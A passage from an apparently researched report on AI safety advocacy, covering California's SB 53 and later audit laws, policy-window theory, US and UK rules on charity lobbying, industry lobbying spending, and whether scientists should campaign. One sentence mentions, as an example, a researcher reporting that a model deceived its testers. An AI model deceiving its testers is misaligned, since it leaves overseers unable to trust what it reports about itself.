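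Politics had become more favourable to SB 53, though no AI disaster had forced Newsom to act. On 1 July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and Wiener expanded SB 53 eight days later. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September, which made it harder for opponents to say that no serious AI company could accept the rules.

New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, without a panel like Newsom's. But before Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she negotiated changes that brought it much closer to SB 53. The California experts may therefore have influenced New York's law without briefing anyone in Albany, which would make New York less useful as a comparison.

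California legislators later returned to the audits they had cut from SB 53. By September 2026 Newsom had signed SB 813, under which a state agency will designate private organisations to assess the risks of advanced models, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. The nonprofit Fathom had promoted SB 813 when the bill first appeared in 2025. Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield had put forward the general idea in 2019, when they proposed that governments license private bodies to regulate AI.

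### Policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon explained why a proposal may wait for years and then advance within weeks. *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) draws on 247 interviews with people in and around the US government who worked on health and transport. Kingdon described three largely separate streams of problems, proposals and politics. Problems come to officials' attention through accidents, statistics and complaints. Specialists develop proposals, often before anyone in power wants them. Elections and shifts in public mood change what leaders will support.

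A policy window is a short period when these come together and a proposal has a real chance. A disaster or an election can open one. It closes when attention moves on, the people in charge change, or officials feel they have done enough. Advocates need a proposal ready in advance because there may not be time to write a good one once the window opens.

Kingdon also described a long process of "softening up", in which advocates repeat an idea through papers, speeches and meetings until it no longer sounds strange. ControlAI's briefings fit this description well. Kingdon thought that a crisis seldom put a subject on the agenda by itself and usually strengthened a worry people already had.

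The theory's main weakness is that it is easy to apply after the fact. If a bill passes, its supporters can say that a window opened, and if it fails, they can say that the window closed too soon. Lawmakers may also rush to act while a window is open. Smith complained that the British government's AI clause arrived so late that Parliament would have about one day to examine it.

### Did events do most of the work?

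There is a good case that outside events did more than the briefings to move lawmakers to act. Before the attack in July 2026, ControlAI had been briefing British parliamentarians for more than a year and a half and had signed up about 125 of them, but its campaign had produced only debates that decided nothing and a clause that never came to a vote. Ministers wrote their own clause within about three months of the attack. In Washington, Coxon's post had more visible effect in three days than the Center for AI Policy's 406 meetings had in two years, and far more members of Congress reacted to it than ControlAI is known to have met.

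The other interpretation is that the briefings prepared people and proposals that events then made useful. NC12 was four months old at the time of the attack, and ControlAI's bill was ready before Coxon posted. Berger could connect the attack to superintelligence within days because she already knew the argument. The members of Congress who moved fastest also had earlier bills or positions to return to, although some had developed these without any known help from nonprofits.

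The second reading explains which proposals were available better than it explains which ones governments chose. Britain's government chose inspections and learning from incidents over the shutdown power ControlAI proposed, and OpenAI supported the Senate talks more than the safety groups did. SB 53 is the exception, because much of what the nonprofits had worked on became law. But it revised a bill the legislature had already passed, and the governor had said what he disliked about that bill. Preparation probably helps most when advocates can offer something close to what a government is willing to do, and ControlAI's proposed ban on superintelligence was far from that.

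The two readings can both be true, which makes credit hard to divide. If Britain's clause needed both the attack and a Parliament that already knew about the danger, either could be given full credit for it. A donor who adds up the claims of every group involved would then count the same law several times.

### What would separate the two readings?

The quickest test would be in Congress, because ControlAI knows which offices it had briefed before 8 September and members' public statements are on record. A researcher could compare the share of briefed and unbriefed offices that called for action that week, matching them by party, committee and what each member had previously said about AI. If the shares were about the same, the briefings probably made little difference to the reaction. A higher share among briefed offices would be some evidence that the briefings had an effect, but not proof,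 since those offices weren't chosen at random.

Other countries had the same news from July to September without the same campaigns. Nobody seems to have checked whether legislators in Australia, Ireland or the Netherlands proposed emergency powers over AI just as quickly. If they did, outside events were probably enough to move lawmakers to act.

Earlier drafts of the British clause, ministers' consultation records and interviews might show whether officials started from NC12, Spencer's amendment or no existing text. If a bill in 2026 or 2027 reuses parts of the Center for AI Policy's model legislation, similar evidence could show whether the center's work outlasted it.

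Campaigns could also record their predictions before the next incident. ControlAI could deposit a sealed list of the legislators it expects to act within a month of the incident and the measures it expects them to propose, along with a similar list of legislators it has never met. After the incident, the lists could be checked against what the legislators did, and ControlAI would not be able to choose which successes to count.

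## When does informing become lobbying, and how do funding and trust affect it?

A nonprofit that claims credit for a law is saying it influenced legislators, and US tax law limits how much of that a charity may do. Most US charities and private universities fall under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which exempts them from income tax and lets their donors deduct gifts. In return, according to the Joint Committee on Taxation's *Present Law and Background Relating to the Federal Tax Treatment* (2022), they may not take part in election campaigns, and lobbying may not be a substantial part of their work. The Center for AI Policy could endorse a congressman for re-election only because it was a different kind of nonprofit.

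### How much may a charity lobby?

The IRS, the US tax authority, normally decides case by case what counts as substantial lobbying. It considers the money a charity spends on lobbying and the hours its staff and volunteers put in. A charity that lobbies too much in a single year can lose its exemption and owe tax on all its income. Because there is no fixed limit, a cautious university lawyer may tell researchers to stay away from Congress, even though the rule allows some lobbying.

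Charities other than churches and private foundations can choose to follow a cap on lobbying spending instead. The table applies the rates in the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* to a charity that spends $2 million a year on its charitable work.

| Part of the budget | Share it may spend on lobbying | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Second $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
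| Third $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Last $500,000 | 5% | $25,000 |
| Whole $2 million | 12.5% | $250,000 |

At the rate Horizon pays its fellows, $250,000 would employ one person full-time and another for most of the year. If the charity spent $300,000 on lobbying, it would owe a 25% tax on the $50,000 above the cap, or $12,500. It would risk losing its tax exemption only if it lobbied too much over a four-year period. The cap rises with a charity's budget until it reaches $1 million at a budget of $17 million.

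A charity can spend only a quarter of the allowance, or $62,500 in this example, on grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to contact legislators about specific legislation. An American charity that ran an email tool like ControlAI's to support a particular law would have to pay for it out of that amount. Volunteers' unpaid time counts under the ordinary test but not towards the cap, so a charity with many volunteers has a good reason to choose the cap.

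### Three conversations with a legislator

*Public Charity Excise Taxes* (2020), part of the Code of Federal Regulations, sets out the rules for charities that choose the cap on lobbying spending. Under these rules, a charity that talks to a legislator or staffer is lobbying only if it refers to specific legislation and expresses a view on it. Specific legislation includes proposals that haven't been introduced, so a charity that hands over its own draft bill and asks for support is lobbying.

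A charity's researcher can explain to a senator why developers might lose control of an AI system without lobbying, as long as the researcher takes no position on a bill. This is true even if Congress is debating several bills on the subject. The rules also exempt nonpartisan analysis, which can conclude that Congress should pass a particular bill if it presents the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to reach their own conclusion. The analysis must not tell readers to contact their legislators, and the charity must not send it only to people on one side.

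The regulations use pesticides as an example. A report that weighs their benefits and dangers counts as nonpartisan analysis even if it calls for a law, but a fact sheet that leaves out the contrary evidence does not. To qualify, a report on AI that endorsed a licensing bill would likewise need to include the views of experts who think catastrophe is unlikely. The volunteers' cheat sheet, which gave 10% as the lowest estimate of the danger, would probably not qualify.

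If a committee asks a researcher in writing for technical advice, the answer is not lobbying, but volunteering testimony against a bill is. The request has to come from the committee or the legislature, so a written question from one senator's aide does not qualify for this exemption. Because much of the follow-up to a private briefing consists of questions from individual aides, a charity has to check whether each reply takes a side on a bill.

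Finally, if the researcher asks the senator to cosponsor a bill, that is lobbying, and the charity has to count the cost, including part of the researcher's salary, against its lobbying allowance. A request to sign a general statement is harder to classify. The regulations describe a charity that asks people to send legislators a coupon saying "I support a drug-free America", which isn't lobbying because no particular proposal goes by that name. ControlAI's British statement also names no bill, so an American charity could probably circulate something similar without using any of that allowance.

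| | US charity, 501(c)(3) | US advocacy group, 501(c)(4) | Charity in England and Wales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining a risk | Not lobbying if it takes no view on a bill | Allowed | Allowed if it serves the charity's purpose |
| Answering a committee's written question | Not lobbying | Allowed | Allowed if it serves the charity's purpose |
| Asking for support for a bill | Lobbying, which counts towards the limit | Allowed without limit | Allowed if it serves the charity's purpose, but not as its only continuing activity |

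The rules cover legislation but not the work of government agencies. Orpheus submitted a proposal for licensing advanced AI to a federal agency that had asked for comments. Writing the proposal would not normally count as lobbying under these rules, but asking a staffer to turn it into a bill would.

### The other kind of nonprofit

The Congressional Research Service (2010) explains that groups organised under section 501(c)(4) can do unlimited lobbying and some campaigning in elections. The Center for AI Policy was one of these groups. Their donors get no tax deduction. If a deduction would save a donor 30 cents in tax for every dollar given, a $10,000 gift to a charity would cost the donor $7,000, while the same gift to a 501(c)(4) would cost the full $10,000. Private foundations must pay a tax on money they spend on lobbying.

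Some organisations run both a charity and a political arm, as the Center for AI Safety has done. The charity publishes research and the political arm asks legislators for their votes, though a legislative staffer who meets with both may not notice the difference. The two have to keep separate accounts, because the charity must count an employee's pay as its own lobbying spending when it lends that employee to help the political arm lobby.

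Charities in England and Wales have no spending cap. Their regulator, the Charity Commission, lets them campaign to change the law to further a charitable purpose, but they may not support a party or candidate. Changing the law also can't be the purpose itself. In 1981 the High Court refused charitable status to a trust set up by Amnesty International because some of its aims involved changing foreign governments' laws and policies. A charity that educates people about technology could therefore support Sobel's bill, but a group founded only to ban superintelligence would probably not qualify as a charity.

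### What companies spend

Companies face no such limit on lobbying. Meta spent $26.29 million on federal lobbying in 2025 and hired 89 lobbyists, about one for every six members of Congress, according to Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*. Meta therefore spent about $1 million every two weeks, as much as the largest charity can spend in a year under the cap. Issue One campaigns against the influence of money in politics, but its figures come from disclosures that companies must file.

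Issue One puts lobbying spending by Alphabet, Google's parent company, at $16.62 million. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* gives Bloomberg's lower figure of $13.10 million. Fortune (2026) notes that Alphabet files through several subsidiaries, and the figures may differ because the two counts include different ones.

The companies that specialise in AI spent much less. OpenAI spent $2.99 million, about 70% more than in 2024. Anthropic spent about $3.1 million, the sum of quarterly figures from Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026) and *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Both have since increased their spending. Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). POGO's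 *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 61% more than a year earlier.

These totals are a poor measure of lobbying against AI safety laws. Meta also lobbies on children's online safety, taxes and trade, and the disclosures do not show how much of the money was spent on AI. The totals also leave out campaign donations and the cost of lobbying state legislatures. In addition, companies do not all want the same thing. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 and lists AI safety standards among the subjects it lobbies on, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, was exaggerating when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". But a company that supports regulation still has a commercial interest in the details,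 such as whether a rule also applies to smaller rivals.

### Who meets British ministers

British companies do not have to publish what they spend on lobbying, so researchers count meetings instead. lgonza, whose group collaborates with ControlAI, counted at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its supporters across government departments. At the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which led on AI until the government broke it up in 2026, there were 8.7 industry voices for every one from outside the industry.

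Transparency International UK, which has no stake in ControlAI, has since found a similar volume of lobbying. Its *AI lobbying of ministers up eleven-fold since 2022* (2026) counted 42 AI-related lobbying contacts in 2022 and almost 500 in 2025. These figures aren't directly comparable with lgonza's because they include Scottish ministers and members of the Scottish Parliament.

A government that wants companies to invest in Britain or submit their systems for testing has to talk to them, so meeting companies is part of a minister's job. When an MP asked in February 2025 about ministers' meetings with the AI industry, the minister, Feryal Clark, answered that the government was committed to building a globally competitive AI sector, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A high number of meetings may therefore reflect the government's own plans more than the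 industry's persistence.

The imbalance extends beyond AI. Spotlight on Corruption's *Levelling the playing field* (2025) studied access to government more widely and found that 82.6% of the people meeting ministers and officials represented businesses, while 8.2% represented civil society groups, academics and unions combined. That ratio, about ten to one, is slightly more lopsided than lgonza's for AI. If businesses dominate ministers' meetings on most subjects, AI safety groups would probably gain more from a general rule about whom ministers consult than from complaining about AI companies.

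Counting meetings also misses influence through people who change jobs, since someone who helped write a government's AI policy can probably find out how ministers think without a formal meeting. Matt Clifford, who advised the prime minister on AI and wrote the government's plan for expanding its use, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic in 2026 and intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public research funder. Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a published letter (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026) and asked what safeguards the government had put in place.

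### Whom do legislators trust?

Legislators seem to trust university research more than research from advocacy groups and think tanks, which ask for their time most often. Scott and colleagues say so in a paper on their trial of emailed fact sheets, but the evidence is limited because they cite a 2014 book chapter on education policy. They also cite a study in which more than half of state legislators valued research highly but less than a quarter said they had access to good research, and trust in universities does little for legislators who never hear from them.

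Schiff and colleagues asked 129 state legislators to rank seven kinds of people and organisations by how important it was to listen to them on AI. On average, Democrats ranked academics and think tanks second and Republicans ranked them third. Both parties ranked them second on the social and ethical effects of AI. Republicans ranked private companies far higher than Democrats did. The survey grouped academics with think tanks, so the results don't show whether legislators prefer one to the other. A legislator might also think it important to listen to a company without believing what it says.

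The experiments in which legislators responded to briefings from a staffer but not from lobbyists are better evidence because they measured what legislators did. Their results are also consistent with the trust that staff in California placed in neutral research bodies.

Universities may not deserve all of this trust. Much academic research on AI depends on companies' money or computing power, and legislators can't tell that from a professor's title. Critics have raised similar doubts about congressional fellows and reporters whose salaries come from donors worried about AI. A legislator could reasonably ask every adviser, including professors, who pays them and what the funder wants.

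### Should scientists campaign?

Scientists who want to stay out of campaigns argue that their credibility is limited and that they share it with colleagues. A researcher who reports that a model deceived its testers is describing evidence. If the same researcher then tells Congress to ban superintelligence, the advice also depends on judgements on which a computer scientist has no special authority, such as those about the economy, China and how much risk is acceptable. A senator who dislikes the ban then has a reason to doubt the evidence too, and may become more suspicious of other computer scientists, including those who have never campaigned.

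Politicians sometimes dismiss warnings in this way. In October 2026 Britain's AI minister complained of too much "doomerism" in Westminster and wanted a middle ground between that and "boomerism", according to Politics Home's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026). A minister can label a scientist who campaigns for a ban a doomer and then ignore the scientist's test results.

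Experiments on the public suggest that whether advocacy damages scientists' credibility depends on what they advocate. In 2017 John Kotcher and colleagues showed 1,235 Americans statements by a fictional climate scientist. The scientist lost credibility only when recommending more nuclear power stations, not when making a general call for action on climate change or even supporting limits on power stations' emissions. Taking sides in an election seems to be riskier. Floyd Zhang reported in 2023 that when Trump supporters learned that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden, they trusted the journal much less and scientists in general somewhat less. Neither experiment tested legislators, who are more used to people with an agenda.

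The opposite argument is that if scientists stay neutral, only companies will recommend policies to legislators. After a professor describes five options without endorsing any, the next visitor may be a company lobbyist with a finished amendment. On this view, scientists' neutrality does not keep politics out of the decision, because someone else will make the recommendation.

This argument is strongest where companies employ most of the experts, as they do in AI. It is weaker as a reason for scientists themselves to campaign, since nonprofits can employ advocates to do that. Researchers can explain the evidence and leave advocates who have read it to ask for legislators' votes. But legislators pay more attention to famous scientists than to unknown advocates, so campaigns have a strong incentive to make the scientists their spokespeople.

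Yoshua Bengio chairs the neutral International AI Safety Report while also publicly urging governments to act. Nobody seems to have measured whether his advocacy makes legislators trust the report less. It probably helps that his co-writers include people who disagree about regulation, because a sceptical legislator can see that the report does not depend on one person's opinion.

Scientists can recommend a policy without campaigning for it. American tax rules allow a nonpartisan report to reach a conclusion if it treats the evidence fairly, and scientists could follow a similar rule. They could tell a committee which measure they prefer and why, but also give the best reasons against it. This would be less useful to a campaign than an endorsement, but a legislator who disagreed with the recommendation could still use the evidence.

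### The risk of becoming a party issue

Scientists and advocates would both find their work harder if AI safety became a partisan issue. When Schiff and colleagues surveyed legislators in late 2021 and early 2022, before ChatGPT's release, the two parties agreed on a good deal. About regulation, 65% of the legislators thought it better to start immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. When asked to choose, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern rather than easy to manage.

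Democrats and Republicans disagreed more about what to do. Two-thirds of Democrats wanted formal regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans, most of whom preferred less formal oversight. Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less likely to support giving government more capacity and expertise in AI, which would make it harder to reopen the Office of Technology Assessment with votes from both parties.

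Only about 2% of the legislators who received the survey answered it, and nobody from California or Texas did. Those who answered were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues. The survey is therefore better for comparing the parties than for estimating how many legislators want regulation, but even the comparisons rest on about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans.

The researchers also studied how four AI measures became law in three states. In Idaho in 2019, a Republican proposed rules for software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial. Supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased, and opponents denied it. The sponsor then dropped the requirement to prove the software free of bias but kept the requirement to open it to public inspection, and the legislature passed the bill unanimously. In Illinois, both parties supported a 2019 law that made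 employers tell applicants when AI would assess their video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans voted against requiring certain employers to report applicants' race.

The choice of witnesses may matter as well. When Colorado debated insurers' use of AI in 2021, insurance associations testified on one side and civil rights and consumer groups on the other. No academics testified, and the bill passed on party lines. A year later, six academics supported limits on facial recognition, only two industry witnesses opposed them, and more Republicans voted in favour. The academics' testimony was not the only difference, since the second bill restricted government agencies instead of private businesses and a police chiefs' association supported a pause on buying more of the technology. Still, the comparison suggests that legislators receive testimony from professors differently than testimony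 from groups they already associate with opposite parties.

Fear of losing control of AI is not yet partisan. Hawley and Sanders, who agree on little else, both brought in experts to warn senators about it in September 2026. The remedies could still divide the parties, because a licensing agency would enlarge the government and a ban on superintelligence would stop private companies from building it. Advocates can make a partisan split less likely by starting with transparency and incident reporting, which resemble the measures that passed with bipartisan support.

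However, Schiff and colleagues suspect that some early agreement was a "pseudo-consensus", in which Democrats accepted weak rules as a first step and Republicans accepted them partly to avoid stronger ones. If so, an advocate who wins Republican votes for incident reports can't count on the same members to vote for licences later.
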